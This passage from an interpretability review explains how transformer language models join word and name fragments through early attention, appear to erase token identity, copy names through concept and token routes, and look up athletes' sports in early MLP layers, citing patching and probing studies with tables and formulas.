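Information from the first fragment can reach the last one directly, since attention can reach any earlier position, or through the fragments in between. To test for the indirect route, Busigin and Pinter reversed the patch, replacing the state at a middle fragment in a successful run with the one from the failed run. The middle fragments are the same tokens in both runs, so their states can differ only in what they have already picked up from the first fragment. If the replacement damages the result at the last fragment, the last fragment must have received some of the first fragment's information through the middle one.

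In five-token words, each middle position mattered for two or three layers, and those layers were about one deeper for each step along the word. Replacing all the middle states at once lowered canonicity at the last fragment by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. In words of four and five tokens, this drop was 1.4 to 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing each state separately, so the middle positions can partly compensate for one another as relays.

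A drop of 21% is considerable. In the two-token pairs, a run on the wrong word scores about 55% lower than a run on the right one, which is a rough guide to the largest drop possible. But a 21% drop also leaves room for a direct route, such as the head that Lad and colleagues found in Pythia 2.8B. The relays also fit Mehta and colleagues' finding that a model can reproduce parts of a word before the whole.

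### Twelve models

Busigin and Pinter repeated the measurements on twelve models from eight families. In every model, attention first carries information from the earlier fragment to the last one, and the MLPs that matter most for the joined word come at about the same depth or slightly later. The number of layers this takes varies a lot and depends on how the model represents token order.

Attention by itself ignores word order, so every transformer needs a positional encoding. GPT-2 models learn a vector for each absolute position and add it to the token's embedding. Rotary encoding, which the Llama models use, rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so their match depends on the distance between the two tokens. ALiBi lowers the attention score in proportion to that distance.

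The table gives the first layer at which patching the state at the last fragment closed 80% of the gap, for words of two, three and four tokens that differ in their first token.

| Model | Positional encoding | Layers in model | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7b | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
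| Pythia 410M | Rotary | 24 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 1B | Rotary | 16 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Rotary | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned | 24 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | Learned | 36 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | Learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Busigin and Pinter's summary says that models with rotary encoding need 1 to 5 layers to join two-token words, and models with learned positions need 5 to 10. In their per-model results, however, the rotary models finish within layers 1 to 3. The gap widens with longer words. At four tokens, the rotary models need 5 or 6 layers, and the models with learned positions need 11 to 17.

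Model size doesn't explain the difference, because both groups include models of about a billion parameters and models of more than six billion. The training data and tokenizer don't explain it either, since GPT-J and GPT-Neo share both, yet GPT-J closes 80% of the gap at layer 1 and GPT-Neo takes until layer 5. But these two models also differ in size and in other ways, and the five models with learned positions come from only three families. A cleaner experiment would train the same model twice and change only the positional encoding.

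Busigin and Pinter suggest, but haven't tested, that a head with access to relative position can attend sharply to the previous token in one step, while a model with learned positions must first compute which position comes just before the current one.

The difference matters for older work on factual recall, much of which used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. If GPT-J joins names in its first few layers and GPT-2 XL joins them over many, that could explain why *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* found a strong effect of early attention in GPT-J but not in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 XL, joining a four-token word takes until layer 17, later than the layer 15 site that Meng and colleagues found by causal tracing. So for long names in that model, the joining may overlap with fact lookup.

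Models with the same kind of positional encoding can still differ in what joining the fragments adds. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) fed the two halves of 3,432 English words into six models and added the halves' hidden states. They fitted a map that could rotate or reflect the summed vectors but not stretch them, and checked on 687 held-out words whether the whole-word vector nearest to each mapped sum was the right one.

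When each half was fed in separately, so that the halves could not interact, the sum of their vectors still identified the word well in Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and Aya Expanse, but poorly in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. When both halves were in the same input, the sum also identified the word well in the Llama models' middle layers. The Llama result agrees with the patching experiments, since the fragments have to interact before their states resemble the word. But the Gemma result shows that two vectors that never interacted can identify a word when added together, so a good match isn't enough to show that the network joined the fragments.

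### Reading attention from the weights

All of these experiments require choosing inputs. Kamoda and colleagues avoided this by analysing the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer (layer 0 in the numbering above) without running the model. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers.

The analysis works because the input to that layer has a simple form. At position i, it is the token's embedding e_i plus the learned vector p_i for the position. GPT-2 then normalises the sum, which amounts to dividing it by its standard deviation σ_i. If we fold the remaining constant parts of that step into the head's weights, the score that sets how much position i attends to position j is

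s(i, j) = (e_i + p_i) W (e_j + p_j)ᵀ / (σ_i σ_j) + b (e_j + p_j)ᵀ / σ_j

Here W is a matrix and b a vector, both fixed by the head's trained weights. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms, which separate the effect of a token's identity from the effect of its position.

| Term | Depends on | Effect in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| e_i W e_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j) | Current and earlier token | High, in some heads, for tokens that belong together |
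| p_i W p_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j) | Both positions | Rises and falls in waves, high for nearby positions |
| b p_jᵀ / σ_j | Earlier position | Increases steadily towards the current position |
| b e_jᵀ / σ_j | Earlier token | In head 7, higher for rare tokens |
| p_i W e_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j) | Current position, earlier token | Small contribution |
| e_i W p_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j) | Current token, earlier position | Small contribution |

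The first term is the most directly connected with names. Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token and scored all 50,257 vocabulary entries as possible earlier tokens. In head 7, `sap` and `Al` scored highest for `iens`, forming "sapiens" and "Aliens". For `Korea`, "North" and "South" were among the top three, and for `Einstein` the top entry was "Albert". For `Jackson`, the top six included "Michael", "Peter" and "Jesse".

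To measure this across the vocabulary, they compared the scores with how often each pair of tokens occurs in a large collection of web text. Head 7 separated pairs that occur from pairs that don't with an average AUROC of 0.88. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen pair that occurs scores higher than a randomly chosen pair that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other heads have different functions. Head 1, for example, mostly favours earlier copies of the same token, so it reached only 0.40.

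The two position terms push attention towards nearby tokens, whatever those tokens are. Kamoda and colleagues compared this prediction from the model's weights with its attention on real text. Head 7 matched the prediction, but head 1 didn't because its preference for identical tokens outweighed the effect of position.

These are scores for where to attend, and a high score doesn't mean the model has joined the name. "Michael Jackson" and "Peter Jackson" both score highly, and a later step has to tell them apart. The larger GPT-2 models also don't finish joining names this early. Busigin and Pinter found that in GPT-2 Large and XL, copying the entire state at the last fragment after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap.

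Kamoda and colleagues also point out that the decomposition doesn't carry over to many newer models. Rotary encoding doesn't add a position vector to the embedding, and models such as Llama 3 lack the bias vectors that produce the terms with b. They also don't explain how the model avoids joining tokens when it shouldn't, for example when a word is already one token. Busigin and Pinter's small effect for "the cat" shows that Llama-2-7b treats such cases differently, but not how it does so.

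### Nearby tokens first

If the first layers mainly join fragments, text from further back should have little influence on them. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested this in 2023 on arbitrary passages from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. They ran each passage through the model and saved the residual stream at a token. They then ran the model again on only that token and the few before it, and compared the two residual streams at each layer.

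All the states have a large component in common, so a plain cosine similarity would be high for any two of them. The team therefore subtracted the average state μ first:

similarity = cos( h_full − μ, h_short − μ )

With only the last five tokens of context, the similarity was high in the earliest layers, fell gradually until about layer 10, and then levelled off. It was not close to 1 even in the early layers, and using ten tokens usually didn't change that. So some information from further back arrives early, and the team called the result a soft specialisation.

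A high similarity could just mean that early layers change the current token's vector very little. A control for this possibility kept only the current token and a start marker. The similarity was then much lower, even after layer 0, so the model had already taken in information from nearby tokens.

Similarity also depended on the type of token. After layer 0, with ten tokens of context, it was extremely high for tokens made of letters, excluding a short list of common words such as "the" and "of". It was lower for those common words and lower still for punctuation. The team guessed that the model has to join word fragments before it can do much else with them, but can process a comma or an "and" immediately. The first group also included ordinary whole words, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate fragments.

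Busigin and Pinter found something similar when they asked whether the early layers already show that a word will come out badly. They took the splits in the top and bottom fifths for canonicity, and calculated the direction between the average states of the two groups at the last fragment:

d = (μ_successful − μ_failed) / ‖μ_successful − μ_failed‖

To score a new split, they projected its state onto d. At layer 2 of Llama-2-7b, this probe separated successful from failed splits with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words. A probe trained and tested on words in Wikipedia sentences reached 0.97. The direction fitted to isolated words also worked on different words in sentences, with an AUROC of 0.91, but got worse in deeper layers, as context from the rest of the sentence reached the last fragment. Across the twelve models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to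 0.99 in sentences.

They suggest that such a probe could flag a badly joined word before the model finishes its answer. But they left out the middle 60% of splits, where success and failure are hardest to tell apart, so performance on ordinary text would probably be lower. The probe predicts canonicity, which tracks the model's behaviour closely but not perfectly.

### Names that the tokenizer splits

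The main limit of Busigin and Pinter's study is that it includes only words that also have a single-token form, because measuring canonicity requires comparison with the whole word's state. They say that rare words, technical terms and proper names, for which joining arguably matters most, have no such form. It is an open question whether the same mechanism joins them. They also converted all their words to lowercase, so the set contains no capitalised names.

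The model could join the tokens of names more or less reliably than those of the split words in the study. The tokenizer never splits "poor" into `po` and `or`, so the model has had no training on that sequence as a word. The Space Needle appeared as `Space`, `Need` and `le` every time it came up in the training text, which could make the joining more reliable. But many names are much rarer than the words in the study, and a name such as "Neil Young" consists of two separate, ordinary words. Attention did little for "the cat", which also has two words, but that phrase doesn't need a meaning of its own.

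*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) gives some evidence from text split by the tokenizer itself. It traced which components of Llama-2-7b contribute to each state on 1,000 sentences of web text, scoring each component by how close the vector it adds is to the total. In the lower layers, it found "subword merging heads", which move information from a word's earlier tokens to its later ones. These heads were among the most important in their layers when the current token continued a word, and unimportant otherwise. Other important heads mostly took information from the previous token, whatever it was.

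So the expected heads do operate on natural splits. But Ferrando and Voita measured contributions without intervening, so they didn't test whether the model still recognises a word when these heads are switched off. They also didn't report names separately. The closest evidence on names is the "Alexander the Great" example from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, in which the first name came last. That order fits the distance effect in Busigin and Pinter's three-token words, although the example comes from decoding a few names rather than patching.

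## What happens to the identity of the individual tokens?

Joining a name brings information about its earlier tokens to the last one, largely through the early attention that Busigin and Pinter traced in Llama-2-7b. But by around layer 10 of 32, Feucht and colleagues' probes had become much worse at reading the previous token from the last token of a name, such as `Star` from `Wars` in "Star Wars", and worse at reading the last token itself. They had expected the vector at the last token to contain some record of the previous one, and this loss is called token erasure. Models can still copy a name from a prompt exactly, and can often identify which letter a word ends with, so either the information survives somewhere or the model can reconstruct it.

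### Probes for neighbouring tokens

Each of Feucht and colleagues' probes takes the hidden state at one position in one layer and scores every vocabulary entry as a candidate for the token i places away. The five offsets cover the three previous tokens (i = −3, −2, −1), the current token (i = 0) and the next one (i = 1). Each offset has a separate probe at the embedding, after each of the 32 layers and at the final output, which makes 170 probes per model. They trained the probes on 428,000 tokens from the Pile, for Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, which they chose because the two models' vocabularies differ so much in size.

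On unseen text from the Pile, the probes became less accurate from layer to layer at identifying the previous and current tokens, and more accurate at identifying the next token. So some loss is normal as a network computes its prediction. To test whether names behave differently, Feucht and colleagues used CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' collection of factual statements such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". They kept only the prompts that each model completed correctly, which left 5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b.

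At the last subject token, accuracy on the current and previous tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. Other tokens in the same prompts showed no such drop. The paper's text says that the earlier tokens of a name show a weaker drop, but the plot's caption says that only last tokens show it. In either case, `Star` keeps more information about the current and previous tokens than `Wars` does.

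The most informative comparison is between names of different lengths. In a two-token or three-token name, the token before the last one belongs to the name, and probe accuracy on that token drops. When the name is a single token, the token before it is an ordinary word, and the probes could identify it at rates near 100%, better than at tokens outside names. So being a subject isn't enough to cause the loss; the previous token has to be part of the same name. This is good evidence that erasure is related to joining tokens into a name, but the comparison covers only the previous token, so it doesn't show whether a one-token name also loses its own identity.

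Feucht and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the probes did poorly on the last tokens of names because they had seen too few names in training. If that were the cause, the probes would have done as poorly on the first and middle tokens. Feucht and colleagues also counted how often the test sequences occurred in the probes' training text, and found similar rates for subjects and for other sequences, with a median of zero for both.

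The CounterFact prompts are short and follow templates, so the researchers repeated the test on 500 Wikipedia articles, about 256,000 tokens. They used an automatic tagger to find the names of people, places and organisations, leaving out dates, percentages and other numbers. The last tokens of these names showed the same drop. So did the last tokens of ordinary words that the tokenizer splits, such as "intermittent". The Llama-2-7b test included 80,606 of these words. The researchers separated words at spaces, though, so "together," would count as a multi-token word ending in a comma. Some of the measured effect may come from punctuation.

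### The erasure score

If erasure marks the places where a model joins tokens, it should be possible to run the argument in reverse and use erasure to find the joined sequences. Feucht and colleagues built a score for this. Its basic quantity is the drop in the probability that a probe gives to the correct token between layer 1 and layer 9:

δ(t, i) = P(token at t + i, read from position t at layer 1) − P(token at t + i, read from position t at layer 9)

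A large δ means that the state at position t has lost the token i places away. Now take a candidate sequence from position p to position q, with n tokens. If the model treats it as a unit, we expect three things. The last token should lose itself, so δ(q, 0) should be large. Each token should lose the earlier tokens inside the sequence, so those δ values count in its favour. Tokens before p should stay readable, so any loss there counts against it. This gives

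ψ(p, q) = [ δ(q, 0) + Σ s(t, i) δ(t, i) ] / (1 + 2n)

The sum runs over every position t from p to q and over the offsets i = −2 and i = −1. The sign s(t, i) is +1 if position t + i lies inside the sequence and −1 if it comes before p. Dividing by 1 + 2n, the number of δ values involved, makes sequences of different lengths comparable.

One example is the name "Neil Young" in the phrase "songs by Neil Young", where we treat each word as one token. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

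| Token to recover | Read from | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Drop | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Young` | `Young` | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.60 | + |
| `Neil` | `Young` | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | + |
| `by` | `Young` | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | − |
| `by` | `Neil` | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | − |
| `songs` | `Neil` | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | − |

The signed drops add up to 0.95, and dividing by 5 gives a score of 0.19. The same numbers also give a score for `Young` alone. The sequence then has one token, so the loss of `Neil` counts against it:

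(0.60 − 0.70 − 0.20) / 3 = −0.10

The pair scores higher than its second half, which is what we want from a method that is looking for whole names.

If the tokens before the sequence stay exactly as readable, only 2n − 2 of the δ values in the formula can add to the total, and none can exceed 1. The score then can't exceed (2n − 2) / (2n + 1), which is 0.40 for two tokens, 0.57 for three and 0.67 for four. But the highest-scoring sequences that Feucht and colleagues list for Llama-2-7b include "storm" (two tokens, 0.716), "lower case" (three, 0.736) and "excursion" (four, 0.713). If these scores follow the published formula, tokens before those sequences must have become easier to read between layers 1 and 9, perhaps because attention hadn't yet carried their information forward by layer 1. So a high score can reflect the context before a word as well as erasure within it.

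### How much of a vocabulary the score recovers

Feucht and colleagues split a document into units by scoring every possible sequence in it, then accepting sequences from the highest score down and skipping any that overlapped with one already accepted. To get a list for a whole model, they ran this on 500 Wikipedia articles and kept the multi-token sequences that appeared more than once. The same articles yielded 1,808 sequences for Llama-2-7b and 892 for Llama-3-8b.

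They then compared these lists with the multi-token words and names that the documents contained.

| Model | Text | Recovered sequences that are words or names | Share of multi-token words recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | Wikipedia | 44.9% | 1.6% |
| Llama-2-7b | Pile | 29.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3-8b | Wikipedia | 5% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3-8b | Pile | 3% | 0.1% |

The method finds almost none of the vocabulary it is meant to find, partly because a sequence had to appear at least twice to make the list, while the comparison included every multi-token word in the documents. The 44.9% may also be too high. It is the sum of 30.6% for words and 14.3% for names, and a name such as "Kuwait", which is on the list and takes four tokens, could be counted in both.

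The result also depends heavily on using layer 9. Comparing layer 1 with layer 5 or layer 13 instead reduced recall on Wikipedia to 0.2% and 0.3% respectively, with little change in precision.

The highest-scoring sequence in a document is not always a unit of meaning. In an article about an Australian swimmer, it was "Australian Institute" for Llama-2-7b, which is only part of "Australian Institute of Sport". For Llama-3-8b, it was most of a clause, "After the Games she commented", including its punctuation. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-8b's implicit vocabulary consists of longer expressions because its tokenizer already covers many more whole words than Llama-2-7b's. Some entries in the implicit vocabulary fit this idea, such as "gold medalists" and "Chuck Liddell", a fighter's name. Others, such as "its population was", look more like common phrasing than units of meaning.

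I would trust the probe results much more than the recovered vocabulary. The probes showed erasure at the ends of known names in both models, so the 5% for Llama-3-8b probably reflects a weak score more than a failure to join tokens. Feucht and colleagues call their evidence preliminary because nobody has an independent list of the sequences that a model treats as units. They also tested only Llama models and only names that those models recognised, so we don't know whether the name of an invented town or an obscure person shows the effect.

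### Lost, moved or left behind

A falling probe score has at least three explanations, and they could all be true at once.

Feucht and colleagues propose overwriting. A layer can remove the trace of `Star` from the state at `Wars` by adding a vector that cancels it, or it can add so much else that the trace becomes hard to detect. The state would then represent the films and hold little information about the tokens that name them.

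In a rotation, the information stays at the same position but moves to directions that the probe doesn't read. Each layer has its own probe, which would learn any rotation that affected all tokens equally. To lower the probe's accuracy, the rotation would have to be specific to the ends of names. We could test this by training a probe only on those positions, which Feucht and colleagues don't report doing.

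A model that can retrieve an earlier token's identity from that token's own position does not need to store it at the last token. The state at `Star` still identifies `Star`, and later positions can attend to it directly. A model could therefore copy "Star Wars" from the prompt even if the state at `Wars` contained only facts about the films.

The probes limit what we can infer. A state that represents the singer Neil Young implies that the previous token was `Neil`, but a probe can use this only if it has learned it for that particular name, and most of the test names never appeared in the probe's training text. So the probes can detect a general code for "the previous token was `Neil`", but can't easily detect a representation of the whole name that implies its tokens. Erasure is therefore compatible with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that Llama-2-7b can write out many split words from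 a single vector.

### Two ways of copying

A model that copies text must recover the identity of its tokens, so copying is a natural test of where that identity survives. Researchers have long known about induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a previously seen sequence one token at a time. If "waxwing" appears in a text as `w`, `ax`, `wing`, then at the next `w` an induction head attends to the earlier `ax` and raises its probability. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) investigated whether other heads copy whole words.

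The test uses a sequence of random tokens, then a name, a line break, and the same random tokens again.

1. In the clean run, the prompt continues up to the first token of the name, so the model should predict the second token, for example `ax` after `w`.
2. In the corrupted run, different random tokens replace everything before the line break, so the name isn't there to copy.
3. The researchers take one head's output from the clean run at the position just before `w`, put it into the corrupted run, and measure how much the probability of `ax` rises.

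The patched head acts before `w` appears. If it copied only the next token, it would raise the probability of `w`. A rise in the probability of `ax`, one step later, suggests that the head carries the whole name. Averaged over 1,024 CounterFact subjects, this rise is the head's concept copying score:

score = average of [ P(second token; head patched) − P(second token; corrupted run) ]

The token copying score uses random tokens in place of the name and measures the probability of the first one. It was uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the concept copying score in all four models tested (Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b), so different heads copy concepts and tokens, with some overlap. The heads that copy concepts attend mostly to the last token of a name, such as `ane` in "windowpane", and those that copy tokens attend to whichever token comes next.

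Single heads have tiny effects. The strongest concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by about 0.1 percentage points, roughly ten times the effect of the next strongest. A head might also carry a list of upcoming tokens instead of a meaning. Some heads did raise the probability of the second token in a random sequence, but the largest of these effects were at most a third as large as those for names.

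Disabling many heads together gives stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues gave the models lists of ten words to copy, translate or replace with synonyms, and replaced each chosen head's output with its average. Without the concept heads, Llama-2-7b got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but not at literal copying. Without the token heads, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still do the other tasks. It could still copy English words with either group removed. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but removing the token heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9b.

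With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence that it should have copied, dropping the phrase "not without pleasure" and changing a preposition. Llama-3-8b rewrote a four-line Python loop as one equivalent line. The paper compares this with a patient who, after a brain injury, read the word "canary" as "parrot".

The concept route is roughly what we would expect if the last token of a name had lost its spelling, since heads read from that position and transport a meaning. In another test, the researchers took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them into a run translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child".

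The token route supports retrieval, because its heads go back to individual tokens. A token-copying head looks for a position that records which token came before it. At `ax`, that record has to contain `w`. But erasure removes this kind of record from the last token of a name, and many of the token heads are in late layers, after the erasure. So if erasure were complete, these heads should have trouble with the last token of a familiar name.

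The 2025 experiments don't show whether they do. The researchers identified the token heads with random sequences, which aren't names, and the list tasks counted only the first token of each word. A model may not need to copy the last token of a name. After `Space` and `Need`, for example, it can probably predict `le` without copying it. "Neil Young" would be a harder test, since `Diamond` could just as well follow `Neil`.

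### Separate subspaces for spelling and meaning

There is also some evidence for the rotation explanation. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used the copying heads as filters. The product OV of a head's output matrix O and value matrix V extracts from any vector the information that the head would write into the stream. They summed these products over the 80 highest-scoring concept heads to get one transformation, and over the 80 highest-scoring token heads to get another.

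The transformations were tested on analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, using the states at the last tokens of words in Llama-2-7b. The nearest word to the result was correct 80% of the time after the concept transformation and 47% of the time with the untransformed states. The token transformation worked better for changes in spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. So the vector at a single position can contain information about a word's written form and its meaning in different parts.

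The experiment doesn't show that erased tokens end up in this subspace. It tests whether spelling relations between words hold, which is a much weaker test than identifying the previous token. It also doesn't separate single-token words from multi-token words, and only multi-token words have anything to erase. The term "subspace" is slightly loose, because the summed transformations use all 4,096 dimensions of the stream. However, keeping only the 256 strongest dimensions did not hurt accuracy, so the useful part is much smaller.

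### Copying a name from the prompt

He, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested names directly in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, using the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B. Of their 100 names, 50 were one token long, such as "Einstein", and 50 were two, such as "Emily Dickinson". Each name appeared in a short prompt, for example in a statement that a visitor had signed it in a register, and the prompt ended by asking for the name.

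To see where the name comes from, He and colleagues blocked attention to it from chosen positions, much as Geva and colleagues had done. When the final position couldn't attend to the name, almost every answer was wrong, even though the words in between could still attend to it. So those words don't usually hold a usable copy, and the final position has to get the name from its original tokens. This happens late in the network: when the final position could attend to the name only within a window of 8 to 12 consecutive layers, the model produced the right name with many windows in the second half but none in the first.

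This is the clearest support for retrieval, and it also shows that some information remains at the name's own positions well after the early layers. However, the window tests used only one-token names, which have no earlier token for the model to use, so the tests can't show what a model does with `Emily` and `Dickinson`.

The model can retain which person a name refers to without retaining the exact name. He and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which the final position could attend to the name but the words in between could not. Almost half the time, the model then gave an inexact version, such as "George" for "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". In two of the five prompt types, it often failed completely, for example answering "Mouse" when the name was "Nobel" and the list also contained a mouse. In those two types, the final position attended less to the name than before,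 and restoring its attention brought back the right person in nearly all cases.

The answer "George" is hard to explain if the state at `Orwell` still encodes its token. The late layers seem to have received a representation of the author and produced one of his names from it. If so, token identity was lost in a name that needed no joining, which suggests that adding facts about a person may be enough to erase it. Erasure would then be a less specific sign of joining than the probes imply. But the example comes from a disrupted network, and the disruption might affect how the final position reads the name as well as what the name's position contains.

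The exact spelling seems to depend on the words in between. Restoring their attention to the name in only layers 5 and 6 greatly improved exact copying. He and colleagues conclude that these words guide the later attention without storing the name. A short description after the name could be an exception. When attention to the name was blocked, adding "a physicist" after "Einstein" led to more correct answers, while adding "a human" made little difference.

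### Spelling

Questions about letters test token identity in finer detail than copying does, since a model can copy `le` without using the fact that it ends in "e". In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed for letters in 16 open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using English words of three to nine letters. They compared probes on the word's tokens, in a sentence that asked nothing about the word, with probes at the final position of a prompt that asked about its letters.

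At the word's last token, a probe could identify the last letter with about 86% accuracy on average. The best guess from only the word's length and its set of letters reached 55%. For the first letter, a probe was more accurate on the average of all the word's tokens (about 97%) than on the last token alone (about 89%), which fits the idea that the earlier tokens keep information that the last one lacks.

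These figures are compatible with erasure, because they come from whichever of 12 layers worked best. For the last letter, about 70% of the advantage over the baseline was already present in the token embeddings, before any layer had processed them. A letter could therefore be readable in the embeddings but no longer by layer 10. Acharya and colleagues also point out that their split kept test words out of the training set but not the tokens in them, so some of the score may come from recognising tokens the probe had already seen.

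Asking the question added a separate signal at the final position, in the second half of the network, and this signal was stronger in larger models. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, the final position contained less information about the last letter than the word's own tokens did, while in Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, it contained more. For the last letter, about 70% of the question's effect depended on asking about that letter, and a question about another property of the word added little. The word's length couldn't be read from its tokens, beyond what can be inferred from its set of letters, but it could be read at the final position when the prompt included a request for it and three worked examples.

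So at least some facts about spelling appear only when a prompt needs them, and only in late layers, as in the copying experiments. Those layers might be retrieving the facts from the individual tokens, but Acharya and colleagues list two other possibilities. The layers might compute the answer, or they might put information already there into a form that a linear probe reads more easily. Acharya and colleagues didn't intervene on the network, so they can't tell which explanation is right. They also didn't separate single-token words from multi-token words, and they warn that erasure may make the last token behave differently in the two cases.

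## How does a joined name come to carry facts about its bearer?

Once the network has combined information from all of a name's tokens at the last one, it still has to connect the name with facts, and the separate parts of the name are little help. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but we can't infer anything from this about someone called Michael Duncan.

A short calculation shows why adding up the tokens isn't enough. Suppose the early layers add a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname, and a later layer reads off "plays basketball" as a weighted sum of the result. The score for any name is then a first-name part plus a surname part, so

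score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

because both sides add the same four parts. Any cut-off that both real players pass must therefore let through at least one of the swapped names. To avoid this, some non-linear step has to respond to `Michael` and `Jordan` together, as a logical AND, and the MLPs are the obvious candidates.

### The sports of 1,500 athletes

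Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, looked for this step in Pythia 2.8B, which has 32 layers. They studied only which sport an athlete plays, using 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football. Each prompt had a solved example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and then a line to complete, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They used golf so that the example wouldn't favour any of the three answers.

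The study included only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. This threshold helps exclude lucky guesses, since a model guessing at random among three sports would be right about a third of the time.

In the second post of the series, the Google DeepMind team worked backwards from the answer by replacing each head's output at the final position with its output for an athlete from another sport, but only along the direct path to the prediction. A few heads in the middle and late layers mattered, and these attended mostly to the last token of the name. The most important was head 20 in layer 16. Several of the others drew much of their information from that head's earlier output at the name.

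The specific answer has to come from the name, because the rest of the prompt seems to supply only the general topic. According to *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), the MLPs' direct contribution to the prediction for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" favoured a long list of sports, including squash, skiing and rugby. For prompts about countries and capital cities, this contribution hardly depended on the subject.

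The team combined head 20's OV matrix, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a state, with the model's output vectors for the three sports to get a probe that needs no training:

score(sport) = (h − μ) · OV · u(sport)

Here h is the state at the last name token, μ is the average state and u(sport) is the output vector for the word. Replacing everything from layer 16 onwards with this probe still gave the right sport for 98% of athletes. Its accuracy at earlier layers reached about 90% after layer 6 and levelled off around layer 8.

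Geva and colleagues had seen such facts emerge much later in GPT-2. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top vocabulary entries at layer 25 included "Jr", "Sr" and "Clarence", and hockey terms did not dominate until layer 35. The models and methods both differ. A ranking of the whole vocabulary shows a fact only once it outweighs everything else in the state, while a probe for three sports can detect a much weaker signal.

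### Reducing the model to five MLP layers

The team then tested which parts of the network the task needs. First they gave the model only a start marker and the name, so nothing in the prompt could indicate that the sport would be useful. Then they replaced the output of each attention layer from layer 2 onwards with its average. Neither change reduced performance much, but removing attention in layer 0 or layer 1 reduced it drastically.

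| What remained of the model | Where the probe read the sport | Correct sports |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Not used | 100% (by selection) |
| Full prompt and all attention layers | After layer 15 | 98% |
| Full prompt and all attention layers | After layer 6 | About 90% |
| Name only, attention in layers 0 and 1 only | After layer 15 | 94% |
| Name only, attention in layers 0 and 1 only | After layer 6 | 85% |
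| The same, without MLP 1 | After layer 6 | 81% |
| Reduced model, two-token names only | After layer 6 | 86% |

The last row describes a model simple enough to write down. MLP 0, which depends only on the current token, acts as a second embedding table. The team also fixed the attention weights in layers 0 and 1 at their averages. For a first name f and a surname s, the state entering layer 2 is then

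x₂ = A₀ e(f) + A₁ [ e(f) + m₀(f) ] + e(s) + m₀(s) + b

where e is the token's embedding, m₀ is the output of MLP 0, A₀ and A₁ are the combined linear maps of the heads in layers 0 and 1, and b is a constant that comes from the start marker. Because only the first name goes through A₀ and A₁, `Duncan` as a first name and `Duncan` as a surname give different vectors. Five MLP layers follow:

x(l+1) = x(l) + MLP_l( x(l) ), for l = 2 to 6

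x₂ is a sum of two token vectors. A probe trained on it finds the right sport about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, since some surnames indicate the sport by themselves. The remaining accuracy must come from the five MLP layers, which had no information from the rest of the prompt. Nanda and colleagues call the resulting vector for the whole name a multi-token embedding, which later layers can use much like the embedding of a single token.

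This reduction applies only to two-token names. In the second post, the team suggests that longer names might also reduce to a sum in which each token's vector depends on its position, but they didn't pursue this. The other figures in the table include longer names, so attention after layer 1 can't be essential for most athletes, though an average could hide failures on the longest names. Busigin and Pinter's results for longer words in other Pythia models give some reason to expect such failures. The team also noticed that head 20 attends to a token before the last one for some athletes. They guessed that the lookup happens early in these cases because four tokens of a five-token name can be enough to identify the person.

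### Looking up a name in a single step

In its third post, the Google DeepMind team asked how the five layers, with about 10,000 neurons each, turn a sum of tokens into a sport. The team tested two hypotheses and stated both in a strong form so that experiments could contradict them.

According to the single-step hypothesis, individual neurons detect names directly. One neuron can compute an AND:

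ReLU( is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1 )

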